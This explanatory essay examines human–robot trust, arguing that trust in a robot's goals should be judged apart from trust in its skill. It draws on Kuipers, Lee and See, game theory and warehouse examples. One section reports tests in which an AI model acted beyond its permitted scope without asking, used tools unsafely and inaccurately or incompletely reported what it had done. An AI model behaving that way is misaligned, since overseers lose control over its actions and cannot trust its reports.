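# Trusting a robot's intentions as well as its capabilities in cooperative work

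## What it means to trust a robot's competence and to trust its goals

Human–robot trust is a person's willingness to depend on a robot whose actions they cannot fully check or control. Most research on it has concerned whether people believe that a robot can do its job, but that belief may not be enough for trust. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, describe a passenger who is confident that a self-driving car can handle complex surroundings but suspects that it will compromise road safety to get him to his destination sooner. He may also fear that in an emergency the car would put his life ahead of other people's. Better sensors would settle neither worry, because both concern the car's goals and what it would sacrifice to achieve them.

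Trusting a robot's competence means expecting it to be able to do the task. Trust in its goals, or intentions, is a separate expectation that it will pursue ends and make trade-offs acceptable to the person working with it. "Intentions" here means the goals and priorities a robot uses to choose its actions. The term does not imply consciousness, so a robot can have the wrong intentions without malice.

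### Agents, objectives and cooperation

In *Trust and Cooperation*, Kuipers (2022) uses the standard artificial intelligence definition of an agent: a natural or artificial entity that perceives its environment, builds an internal representation of it and acts to pursue its goals. People and self-driving cars are both agents in this sense.

An agent's objective is whatever its decisions in fact optimise. Engineers often write it as a utility function, which gives every possible outcome *o* a number *U(o)*. The agent then chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

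E[U] = Σ U(o) · p(o | a)

Here p(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* after action *a*, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The formula represents competence and goals separately. A more competent robot is more likely to succeed, which changes the probabilities, while a robot with different goals has a different *U*.

Xie and colleagues gave simulated drones different attitudes to risk in an experiment on when people hand over control. Their utility function was U(o) = (1 − e^(−αo)) / α, where a positive α makes a drone cautious and a negative α makes it seek risk. Suppose two drones with the same equipment, one cautious and one risk-taking, must each choose between a site where they are certain to find two targets and a site where they have an even chance of finding four or none. The average is two targets at either site. With α at 0.8, the value Xie and colleagues gave their cautious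 drones, the safe site scores about 1.00 and the gamble 0.60, so the cautious drone chooses the safe site. With α at −0.2, their value for risk-taking drones, the safe site scores 2.46 and the gamble 3.06, so the risk-taking drone gambles.

Kuipers defines cooperation as two or more agents acting together for a common purpose or benefit. Each agent keeps its own goals, so Kuipers does not count the nodes of a computer network as cooperating when they pass data along. They have too little freedom of decision to be agents. Partners with that freedom can contribute less than their share or take more than their share of the rewards, and vulnerability is exposure to this kind of loss.

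A climber who hangs from a rope risks injury if it fails, but the rope has no goals that could differ from the climber's. The climber's attitude is better called reliance than trust. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work, without assuming it has good will. Philosophers dispute whether people can trust a machine or only rely on it.

### Three definitions of trust

The study of trust in robots took much of its vocabulary from research on people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. The definition covers the action the truster expects but doesn't mention the other party's aims. However, Mayer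 and colleagues apply it only to parties who seem to act with volition, and they include aims in their explanation of where trust comes from.

They also insist that predictability is not the same as trust. If a boss always punishes the bearer of bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they keep bad news to themselves. Cooperation can also happen without trust, either because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal or because the other party's motives will clearly lead it to do what one wants, which leaves little at risk. Trust in goals therefore matters while the goals are still in some doubt.

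*Not so different after all* (Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues, 1998) includes intentions in the definition of trust itself. In the wording that Kuipers quotes, trust is a psychological state in which a person intends to accept vulnerability because of "positive expectations of the intentions or behavior of another". The "or" means that trust can involve a robot's goals but doesn't have to. Someone who expects good behaviour from a robot trusts it under this definition, even if they have no opinion about the objective behind that behaviour.

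Lee and See (2004) adapted the concept of trust to machines in *Trust in automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This definition mentions goals explicitly, but they are the goals of the person who trusts, not the robot's. A robot might help because its objective matches that person's goals, or because a different objective happens to produce the same behaviour for now. The two robots are indistinguishable until circumstances change and their objectives lead to different actions.

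Lee and See also distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. How often people use a machine is therefore a poor measure of how much they trust it, and an even worse measure of whether they trust its goals.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

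Mayer and colleagues traced trust to three qualities that a person perceives in the other party and to the person's own general readiness to trust.

- **Ability** is the set of skills that gives a party influence within some domain. It does not carry over automatically: a firm may trust a brilliant analyst with its figures and still not want that analyst to make the first call to an important customer.
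- **Benevolence** is how far the other party seems to want to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Their example is a mentor who helps a junior colleague with no duty to do so and no outside reward.
- **Integrity** is adherence to a set of principles that the person finds acceptable. Consistency alone does not qualify. A party that seeks profit at all costs may stick to its principle faithfully, and it still lacks integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejects the principle.

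A person's ability, integrity and goodwill can vary independently. A very able manager known for integrity may have no particular attachment to a junior employee. The employee would then be unwise to confess a mistake, because the manager might use the information to help the company at the employee's expense. A well-meaning manager with little ability could also harm the employee's career by telling the wrong people.

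Ability is part of trust in competence, while benevolence and integrity are both part of trust in goals. The example of the passenger in the self-driving car shows why trust in goals requires both. A car that ranks his life above everyone else's is about as benevolent towards him as a car could be, but he still distrusts it because it violates a principle he holds about other people's lives.

Ability, integrity and benevolence apply less neatly to machines. Lee and See match ability to a machine's performance (what it does), integrity to its process (how it operates) and benevolence to its purpose (why its designers developed it). Process concerns whether the machine's algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. An algorithm can fail that test because it plans badly, which is a matter of competence, or because it has the wrong priorities, which is a matter of goals.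 Purpose is hard to treat as the machine's own goal, since Lee and See hold that automation lacks intentions and merely embodies those of its designers.

Lee and See's restatement of benevolence is more useful here. Mayer and colleagues described benevolence as wanting to do good to someone, while Lee and See describe it as how far the trusted party's intents and motivations align with those of the person who trusts. Their version comes close to goal alignment, the degree to which a robot's objective matches what its human partner wants, and it makes sense even for a machine that feels nothing. In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, a review of 101 papers, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) still regard the older scheme of ability, benevolence and integrity as highly pertinent to robots. They argue that users often treat machines as if they were human and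 judge them by social rules of thumb, which is a claim about how people judge robots and doesn't imply that robots are benevolent.

### One dropped delivery, four remedies

In a hypothetical warehouse, a robot carries cartons of glassware from the shelves to a packing bench. The packer there wants her orders complete and unbroken before the truck leaves. One afternoon a carton lies smashed in the aisle.

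If the robot is highly skilled and shares the packer's goals, the breakage probably resulted from a choice she would have made herself. For example, the robot braked hard to avoid a colleague who stepped out from behind a shelf, and the carton slid off. The warehouse then needs a barrier at the end of the shelf rather than a change to the robot.

A robot can share a person's goals but lack the skill to achieve them. For example, it may drop a carton of glassware because its gripper is weak, even though its objective penalizes breakage correctly. The remedy is to repair the gripper, or to give the robot lighter loads in the meantime. Vinanzi and colleagues give an example of the second remedy with the roles reversed. A robot helping someone set a table learns that the person often drops dishes, so it offers to carry the dishes itself and suggests that the person fetch the cutlery.

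A robot can be highly skilled and still have different goals from the packer it works with. Suppose it can deliver 20 cartons an hour driving slowly and break none, or attempt 30 an hour driving fast and break one in ten. Its objective awards one point for each carton that arrives intact and subtracts nothing for a broken one, so it drives fast and earns 27 points an hour instead of 20. The packer would subtract ten points for each of the three broken cartons. By her count, the fast hour is worth 27 − 30 = −3 points and the slow hour is worth 20, so the robot should have driven slowly.

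Now suppose a mechanic fits a better gripper, which halves the breakages. The robot's score for fast driving rises to 28.5, and it keeps driving fast. The packer's score for that hour rises to 13.5, still well below the 20 that slow driving would bring. The new gripper helps, but the robot's objective still favors fast driving. Someone has to change the objective so that a broken carton lowers the robot's score as much as it lowers the packer's, or at least cap the robot's speed until then.

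A robot with both a weak gripper and the wrong objective is the hardest to diagnose. The mechanic inspects the gripper, finds a real fault and fixes it. Breakages fall, so the problem appears solved, but the warehouse now has a skilled robot whose objective still gives no weight to broken glass. Both faults need repair, and there is good reason to correct the objective first, because the remaining breakages are then much better evidence about the gripper.

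### What the robot optimises and what the person believes

The packer sees only the smashed carton, which looks the same in all four cases. She forms a belief about what the robot is trying to achieve from the carton and whatever else she has seen the robot do. Xie and colleagues call this belief inferred intention and distinguish it from the robot's true utility function. She may mistake a weak gripper for reckless priorities, or a deliberate policy for clumsiness.

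People can infer a machine's intentions before they see it act. Lee and See point to earlier research in which operators read a description of what an automatic system was for and placed a high level of trust in its purpose from the start. They add that people may attribute motives to machines as the machines become more sophisticated and take on human characteristics such as speech. A pleasant voice can therefore change what the packer believes about the robot's objective without changing the objective itself.

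A person can trust a robot without that trust being warranted. Engineers use the term calibration, which Lee and See define as the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and the automation's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. When trust falls short of capabilities, people reject machines that would have helped them, as some operators did with automated controllers in paper mills. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) likewise describes calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's objective capabilities and actual performance.

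Neither definition mentions goals. If "capabilities" means what the robot is able to do, a packer who completely trusts the skilled, fast-driving robot is perfectly calibrated, even though she is losing three cartons an hour. If the word also covers goals, so that a robot that keeps breaking glass is not "capable" of delivering it, then knowing that a robot is incapable isn't enough to decide whether to repair the gripper or rewrite the objective. Making that decision was the practical reason for separating the two questions.

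Trust in a robot is therefore warranted only when it matches both the robot's competence and how well its objective aligns with what its partner wants. The packer should have high trust in the fast-driving robot's competence and low trust in its objective. A single overall rating would fall somewhere between the two, understating the robot's competence and overstating its alignment.

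## The case for judging a robot's goals separately from its skill

A packer who judges her robot only by its deliveries will usually make the same decisions as one who also asks what it is trying to achieve. Judging goals separately is worth the trouble only if the difference sometimes matters a great deal. The argument that it does has four steps: cooperation makes each partner vulnerable to the other, a record of success covers only the situations met so far, a robot with some autonomy makes trade-offs that nobody specified, and greater skill can make a wrong goal more harmful.

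### Able, willing and trying

The idea that trust involves two judgements predates today's robots. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone developed a theory of trust for people and software agents. Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, summarises their definition of trust as delegation plus confidence that the other agent will perform the task successfully. On their account, the person must judge that the agent is both able and willing to do the task. Both judgements are needed because a locksmith who can open the door but won't come is no more use than a willing neighbour who can't pick locks.

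A robot is "willing" in this sense if its objective will lead it to do the task when the time comes. Trusting a robot's goals requires more than that. The fast-driving warehouse robot is willing to deliver glassware, but the packer objects to what it sacrifices on the way. The theory supports two judgements rather than one, but the judgement of willingness has to cover how the robot does the task as well as whether it does it.

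Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar distinction in 2018. His *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible but may still fail. By this definition, an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes the operator wants them is aligned but mistaken. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described the stereotypical misaligned system as one working at cross purposes to humanity, such as an AI that wants a world full of paperclips.

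Christiano's definition distinguishes between two robots that look identical in the aisle because both drive too fast with glassware. One is trying to serve the packer but wrongly believes that she cares only about speed. The other is the robot from the warehouse example, whose objective ignores breakages. If she tells both robots what a broken carton costs her, the mistaken robot slows down, while the other keeps driving fast because its score doesn't depend on her wishes. Christiano would count the mistaken robot's fault as poor understanding, which is a matter of competence.

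### Why cooperation leaves partners exposed

A person holding up a heavy shelf while a robot fastens it to the wall needs the robot to stay until the last bolt is in. If the robot leaves for a higher-scoring job, the person is left holding the shelf. Kuipers argues that an agent will act this way whenever it maximises a utility measure that leaves out trust. His example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game in which two partners in crime, held in separate cells, must each decide whether to testify against the other.

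Each prisoner can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that prisoner goes free and the other serves four years. If both testify, each serves three. Utility is the negative of the number of years in jail, and each cell gives your utility and then your partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
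| **You cooperate** | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| **You defect** | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

Defecting gets you 0 instead of −1 if your partner cooperates, and −3 instead of −4 if your partner defects. Defecting is therefore one year better either way, and your partner faces the same choice. Two utility maximisers will both defect and serve six years in total, instead of the two they would serve if both stayed silent. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

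*Trust and Cooperation* argues that the fault in the Prisoner's Dilemma lies in the model, which leaves out trustworthiness. Neither prisoner has miscalculated or wished the other harm. Kuipers corrects the model by adding 1 to a player's utility for cooperating and subtracting 1 for defecting.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **You defect** | −1, −3 | −4, −4 |

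Cooperating is now one point better whatever the partner does, so both prisoners stay silent. Their behaviour has reversed because their utility function changed, while their information and ability to calculate stayed the same.

The size of the adjustment matters too. With a bonus and penalty of *w* instead of 1, cooperating gains 2*w* relative to defecting, while defecting still saves one year in jail, so the robot cooperates only if 2*w* is greater than 1. A robot with *w* at 0.4 gives some weight to trustworthiness but still betrays its partner every time.

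The same thing happens in larger groups. In the Public Goods Game, players pay into a pool, which the game multiplies and then splits evenly. Suppose four players have 10 coins each and the pool doubles. If everyone pays in, everyone ends with 20. If one player keeps her coins, she ends with 25 and the others with 15. Every player gains by keeping their coins, so selfish players all do, and each ends with the original 10.

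One reply is that partners who expect to meet again have a selfish reason to cooperate. A strategy called tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move, won two tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Kuipers considers this kind of solution fragile, partly because it gives different results for finite and infinite series of games. If the players know which round is last, a selfish player defects in that round because the partner can't retaliate later. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Self-interest may be enough to make a warehouse robot safe for a packer it meets every day, but it is less reassuring to a stranger who meets a delivery robot once.

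Kuipers accepts that a utility function could in principle represent everyone's welfare, but says that in practice it typically represents the agent's own expected reward. His argument is conditional, since the game shows what follows when a utility function has no term for trust, but not how many robots have such a function. A formal model of exploited trust covers a subtler case, in which the robot benefits because its partner assumes it is not trying to influence them.

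### What a good record leaves out

Suppose the warehouse robot spends its first 200 hours carrying towels. It drives fast, delivers 30 cartons an hour and damages none of the 6,000. By the packer's own count a fast hour is worth 30 points and a slow one 20, so she would have chosen fast driving herself. A statistician could add that the damage rate is, with 95% confidence, below about one in 2,000. (With no failures in *n* trials, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.)

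When the glassware arrives, the robot keeps driving fast and breaks one carton in ten. The statistician's figure was correct for cartons like those in the record. But the robot's objective had always given breakages zero weight. This never affected its decisions with towels, so no number of towel deliveries would have revealed it.

Kuipers also argues in *Trust and Cooperation* that models, the simplified descriptions of the world that people and robots reason with, are particularly dangerous when they are mostly correct, because users come to trust them even though they don't account for unusual situations. A model that ignores air resistance works well for a jump from a garage roof, but it would give someone jumping from an aeroplane no reason to wear a parachute.

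Missing knowledge is a fault of competence, however, so it isn't enough to show that goals need their own trust. Engineers can also look for gaps in a robot's knowledge. In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025) had a scripted chatbot question a team, made up of ChatGPT and one of the researchers, about what a robot's model of its surroundings left out. The team revised the model after each round. On 200 random planning tasks for an imagined Mars mission, the gains levelled off at about the sixth round. The researchers don't claim to have eliminated unknown hazards, since the team may only have run out of ideas. They also hold that computers should not make moral judgements alone, so a person has to decide which improvements matter most.

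This step is in some tension with Kuipers's own advice that a robot earns trust by showing that its behaviour consistently follows society's norms. A self-driving car, for example, would obey traffic laws, signal its intentions, take turns and defer to others. But a car with the wrong priorities may also stop at every red light, if that is the best way to avoid a fine.

The two ideas are compatible if some behaviour is better evidence of a robot's goals than the rest. Kuipers notes that a ball bouncing into the street is no threat to a car, but a good driver slows down because a child may be running after it. A car that slows gives up time for someone it cannot see, which is evidence of both its knowledge and its priorities. If it doesn't slow, the observer can't tell whether it failed to think of the child or put its schedule first. Cases are informative when a different objective would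 have produced different behaviour, and years of ordinary driving may contain very few of them.

Kuipers also expects trust to build quickly among cars that share the same ethical knowledge, because the behaviour of one is evidence about all the others. However, any undetected fault in that knowledge would also be in every car.

### Trade-offs that nobody specified

Kuipers points out that people give a robot its goals and planning algorithms, but those algorithms generate subgoals as the situation requires. In his example from the film *Robot & Frank*, an eldercare robot has the goal of keeping Frank, a former jewel thief, active and healthy, so it helps him take up burglary again. Nobody told the robot to weigh Frank's health against the law, but it chose a plan that put his health first. The film is fiction, but a real robot could plausibly generate a subgoal in the same way.

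Most such trade-offs are less dramatic. A self-driving car on a narrowing road has to choose how much to slow down, and so lose time, in case it needs to stop for a hazard that may never appear. In *Trust and Cooperation*, Kuipers argues that this early choice of speed matters more than the much-discussed choice between killing pedestrians and killing passengers, because a car that slows in time never faces the second choice. The passenger is relying on the car's priorities even if no hazard appears.

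Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, discuss robots that work in teams with emergency or defence workers. Such a robot may have to choose between continuing to watch a target building and helping to evacuate a civilian. Webb and Hunt want it to pass the decision to a human teammate. They doubt that designers can give robots values suited to such situations, and leave people responsible for keeping the robot's goals in line with the team's.

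That is sensible, but it doesn't remove the need to trust the robot's goals. To pass on a decision, the robot must recognise that the decision involves values and rank asking above carrying on. If its objective rewards only time spent watching the building, every interruption lowers its score. Designers can get round this with a fixed rule, such as "stop and call a person whenever a civilian is in view", and the team then only needs to know that the rule works. But in situations the designers didn't anticipate, the team still depends on the robot's priorities.

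### When greater skill does more harm

More skill doesn't always make a wrong goal worse. The better gripper helped the packer even though the robot's objective hadn't changed, because she and the robot both valued intact cartons.

Now suppose the mechanic keeps the old gripper but fits a faster motor. The robot can attempt 60 cartons an hour and breaks one in five, so 48 arrive intact and 12 are broken. Its own score rises from 27 to 48, and it uses the new speed whenever it can. The packer subtracts ten points for each broken carton, so her score is 48 − 120 = −72, even though intact deliveries per hour, the usual measure of performance, are higher than ever.

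Added skill can be risky because it gives the robot new options, as the motor did. A robot that maximises its own utility can't lose from having extra options, since it can ignore any that score worse than what it already does. If its partner has the same utility function, the partner can't lose either. If the two functions differ, the robot may choose an option that is slightly better for itself and far worse for its partner.

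Skill also affects how much people let a robot do. After 6,000 perfect deliveries, a manager may well give the robot the glassware and then the unsupervised night shift. Kuipers makes a similar point about the fear that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. He thinks the real danger is "super-power", since an AI much less intelligent than a person could be catastrophic if it controlled nuclear weapons. Limiting a machine's power therefore also limits the damage it can do. For example, a cap on the robot's speed would protect the packer from the faster motor even if nobody corrected the robot's objective.

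### A current case from software: GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shelved its planned October release of an AI model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's tests had found the model more capable at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

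The model had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that it is hard to get an agent to keep working through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. A score based on completed tasks would have counted the extra persistence simply as an improvement.

In OpenAI's own tests, greater skill had come with greater restraint in the previous release. The company measured how often models went beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did in the situations tested. But the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*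 reports.

Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, in November. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

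The episode shows that one update can make a machine better at its tasks and worse at respecting limits, and that a developer may decide not to release it because of the second change alone. It provides little direct evidence about robots, because OpenAI intended GPT-6.1 Astra for ChatGPT and for Codex, its programming tool. Tests of software give no estimate of how often a warehouse robot would leave its permitted aisle or conceal a breakage. They also don't establish that the model had goals opposed to its users', since training against laziness may simply have gone too far. A robot that took its plans from a model like this could inherit the fault, which is a reason to test such robots.

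OpenAI also found the problem by testing behaviour, which fits the view that reliable performance is enough. People who hold that view can count staying within scope as part of reliable performance.

### What the position has to prove

That reply applies well beyond Astra. If the packer objects to broken glass or to the robot leaving its aisle, a defender of reliability can redefine the task to include keeping cartons intact and staying in the aisle. Once the task includes everything she cares about, trust in competence seems to cover it all. The best answer is that nobody can write the complete definition in advance, and trust in goals covers what the definition leaves out. To defend it, supporters must show that evidence about a robot's objective predicts its behaviour in new situations better than its record alone does. The towel example shows that this is possible, but they need examples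 of real robots that perform equally well in ordinary work and then act on different priorities when circumstances change.

Supporters of judging a robot's goals separately must also show that people can get evidence about those goals. A packer who cannot find out what the robot's objective is gains nothing from advice to judge it, and might do better to limit the robot's speed and inspect the cartons. Supporters must also explain why she should judge the robot's goals rather than the company that set them. Part of the explanation is that the robot generates subgoals for itself, which the company may not know about either.

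The case for judging a robot's goals separately from its skill does not depend on whether people already do so. Experiments on delegation can show whether they do, but if they don't, they may just be overlooking something important.

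## The case that reliability is enough, and the case that only people can be trusted

Two groups of researchers would advise the packer not to ask whether she can trust her robot's goals. Engineers and psychologists who study automation have mostly found that people trust a machine when it performs well, which suggests that she can judge the robot by its deliveries. Several philosophers argue that a robot lacks the motives that trust requires. They would have her rely on the robot but reserve her trust for the people who make and run it.

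### Operators and a simulated milk plant

Bonnie Muir based her influential model of trust in machines on research about trust between people, and the model originally allowed for goals. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, traces where its parts came from. The sociologist Bernard Barber had argued that people expect others to be competent and to show "fiduciary responsibility", the duty to put someone else's interests before their own. Research on close relationships added predictability, dependability and faith, where faith meant confidence that a partner would keep caring in an uncertain future.

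Muir kept the phrase "faith in motives" but redefined it for machines as the expectation that a machine will perform in future situations that its past behaviour doesn't cover. This definition leaves out motives, although a motive is one of the few things that could justify such an expectation. The packer whose robot has carried only towels needs this kind of faith before she hands it the glassware.

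In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) tested the model on people running a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee later rebuilt the task, in which raw milk flows from a vat through a heater and must reach between 70 and 85 °C. Hotter milk burns and goes to waste, while cooler milk returns to the vat. The operator controls the heating by hand and can either set the pump by typing commands or leave it to an automatic controller.

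Operators based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a pump spread to another function of the same pump, but not to separate equipment. Operators used the automation and checked it less often when they trusted it, and did the work by hand when they distrusted it.

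Neville Moray also supervised John Lee, who reported four experiments on a similar plant in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). Lee's statistical model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used three automatic controllers, which is high for a psychological model. These figures don't measure the effect of trust alone, because the model also included operators' confidence in their own manual control and each person's general leaning towards automatic or manual operation.

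These experiments show that trust followed performance in a milk plant. They are weaker evidence about goals, because the pump had no priorities that could conflict with the operator's. It either matched the flow of milk or failed to, so operators who had to rate its "responsibility" had little evidence to judge by. It's not surprising, then, that competence explained their trust better. A pump that saved electricity even when this harmed the milk would have been a fairer test of whether goals matter.

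Later findings about how trust grows also differ from earlier ones. Muir and Moray found that faith best predicted overall trust at first, then dependability, then predictability. When Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students, dependability was the best predictor instead, as it was again in a driving simulator. But once engineering students felt they understood how all the plant's subsystems worked, faith best predicted their trust. The result is small, but it suggests that people who understand a machine may judge it by more than its record.

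### What the pooled experiments measured

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) is the best-known summary of the evidence on robots. It combines the results of separate studies into one estimate. Hancock and colleagues found 29 studies published between 1996 and 2010. Ten supplied correlations between trust and another factor, and 11 supplied differences between experimental groups.

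| Factor | Correlation with trust (*r*) | Studies | Experimental effect (*d*) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.26 | 10 | 0.71 | 11 |
| The robot | 0.24 | 8 | 0.67 | 8 |
| Robot's performance | 0.34 | 5 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Robot's attributes | 0.03 | 5 | 0.47 | 8 |
| The environment | 0.11 | 4 | 0.47 | 5 |
| The person | 0.09 | 7 | −0.02 | 2 |

Performance includes reliability and false alarms. Attributes include the robot's personality, its closeness to the person and how human it looks. The figure *d* is the difference between two groups' average trust, measured in standard deviations. With a *d* of 0.71, there is about a 69% chance that a random person from the high-trust group would trust the robot more than a random person from the other group would.

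The experimental and correlational results are similar for performance. For groups of equal size, a *d* of 0.71 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.33, and the measured correlation was 0.34. The results differ for attributes, where a *d* of 0.47 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.23 but the measured correlation was only 0.03. Hancock and colleagues conclude that performance has the largest influence on trust, but they warn that their experimental estimate for performance comes from just two studies.

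The analysis can't show that performance matters more than goals, because it had no category for goals. Hancock and colleagues' search terms included "failure rate", "predictability" and "robot personality", but none covered what a robot is trying to achieve. They also don't count how many of the pooled studies varied a robot's goals. Judging by title, the closest study in their list is a 2009 study of how robots communicate intentions through seemingly unintentional behaviour, but a robot can communicate the same intentions more or less clearly. If any study did vary a robot's goals, its result was grouped under another category.

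This gap is strange because Hancock and colleagues begin by saying that people must trust a robotic teammate to protect the interests and welfare of everyone else on the team, which is a requirement about the robot's goals. Most of the studies they pooled asked people to rate their trust once, after a particular interaction, and a single rating can't separate doubts about a robot's skill from doubts about its priorities.

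A robot's competence alone can still decide whether people trust it, without anyone needing to consider its goals. The US military sent a robot system called SWORD to Iraq in 2007 to support combat operations. Soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions made it move unexpectedly and they didn't trust it to be safe.

The more recent *A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human-robot interaction* also advises researchers to improve performance where users are unsure how reliable a robot will be. It grouped studies by the kind of risk people faced and ran two statistical models. The model that treated each kind of risk separately was significant, but the one that examined how the kinds of risk relate to each other was not. These results only weakly support putting performance ahead of everything else.

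### Reliability scores instead of trustworthy machines

In 2024 the philosophers John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy argued that designers should build reliable AI instead of trying to build trustworthy AI. They call a machine reliable if it consistently succeeds at its task and would also succeed in relevant situations that haven't arisen yet. In their view, a trustworthy machine must also do the right thing for the right reasons. They think today's AI can't do this, because it neither understands moral norms as norms nor has emotions that would move it to follow them.

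Their more interesting claim is that moral reasons wouldn't help the user. Their example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which child welfare services use when someone reports that a child is being mistreated. It gives each report a score of up to 20. A high enough score triggers a mandatory investigation, and otherwise a human screener decides. The screener needs to know when a score is wrong, and would be no better able to tell if a person of perfect character had produced the scores.

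Dorsch and Deroy would give the screener a short explanation, which might mention a parent's recent drug charge, and a second number showing how confident the system is in the first. They cite experiments in which confidence scores helped people decide when to rely on an AI's advice.

Dorsch and Deroy still see a use for trust between people. You might let your partner cut your hair although they have never done it, because you know they will be careful. Your trust in their character makes up for their lack of experience. Dorsch and Deroy argue that the AI systems they have in mind don't need this substitute, since developers can test them on data with known answers.

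The argument works well for a system with a clear task and familiar cases, provided its confidence is itself accurate. Of all the cases where it is 80% confident, it should be right in about 80%, and that may stop being true when the cases change. The figure must also apply to the case in hand. Dorsch and Deroy mention the F1-score, which combines precision *P* (the share of the system's positive results that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of true cases it finds):

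F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If *P* is 0.9 and *R* is 0.6, F1 is 0.72. But F1 measures performance over a whole set of test cases, so the screener can't use it to decide which of today's reports to doubt, as they could with an estimate for each report.

A harder problem is what counts as the right answer. The Allegheny tool predicts how likely child welfare services are to become involved with a family in the long term, not whether the child is in danger. Screeners have noticed that its scores rise as more allegations come in, even when parents in a custody battle are reporting each other out of spite. Those reports may make official involvement more likely, so the tool's prediction could be accurate and its confidence justified, yet still mislead a screener who wants to know whether a child is safe.

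The packer has the same problem. Her robot could correctly display 95% certainty that driving fast will deliver the most intact cartons, and she would still lose three cartons an hour. A reliability score measures how well a system is likely to do by its own standard, so it is little help to someone who disputes that standard.

### Betrayal and responsibility

The philosophical case starts from how people feel when someone or something they depend on fails them. In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trust differs from reliance because it can be betrayed. Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could set their clocks by him. If he had overslept one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. If he had broken a promise to a friend, the friend could have felt betrayed, because the friend had depended on his good will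 as well as his habits.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies this distinction to machines. He was responding to the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had called for trustworthy AI and said people should be able to trust the technology itself, among other things. Ryan sets five conditions for trusting someone to do something. You must be confident they will do it, believe they are competent to do it, and be vulnerable to what they do. They must also be able to betray you, and you must think they are acting out of good will or because of a commitment to you.

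AI can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability. A passenger in a self-driving car may be confident in it, and is certainly vulnerable to it. But Ryan argues that AI can't meet the other two conditions, because it has no feelings towards anyone and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. He also considers a "rational" account of trust, in which trusting someone means expecting them to act a certain way, whatever their motive. AI can be trusted in this sense, but Ryan calls this reliance rather than trust.

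The computer scientist Joanna Bryson similarly argues that nobody should trust AI, and that people should instead hold the companies and individuals who build and run it to account. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* makes the same distinction about systems that diagnose disease. It accepts that they can be reliable, but raises concerns about what happens to trust between doctors and patients if patients have to depend on the systems.

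The worry about responsibility is the most practical part of this view. Ryan objects to the idea of trustworthy AI partly because it takes attention away from the people responsible for what the AI does. Suppose a manager raised the warehouse robot's speed limit last month, and now tells the packer that the robot has let her down. He makes the breakages sound like the robot's moral failure and leaves out his own decision.

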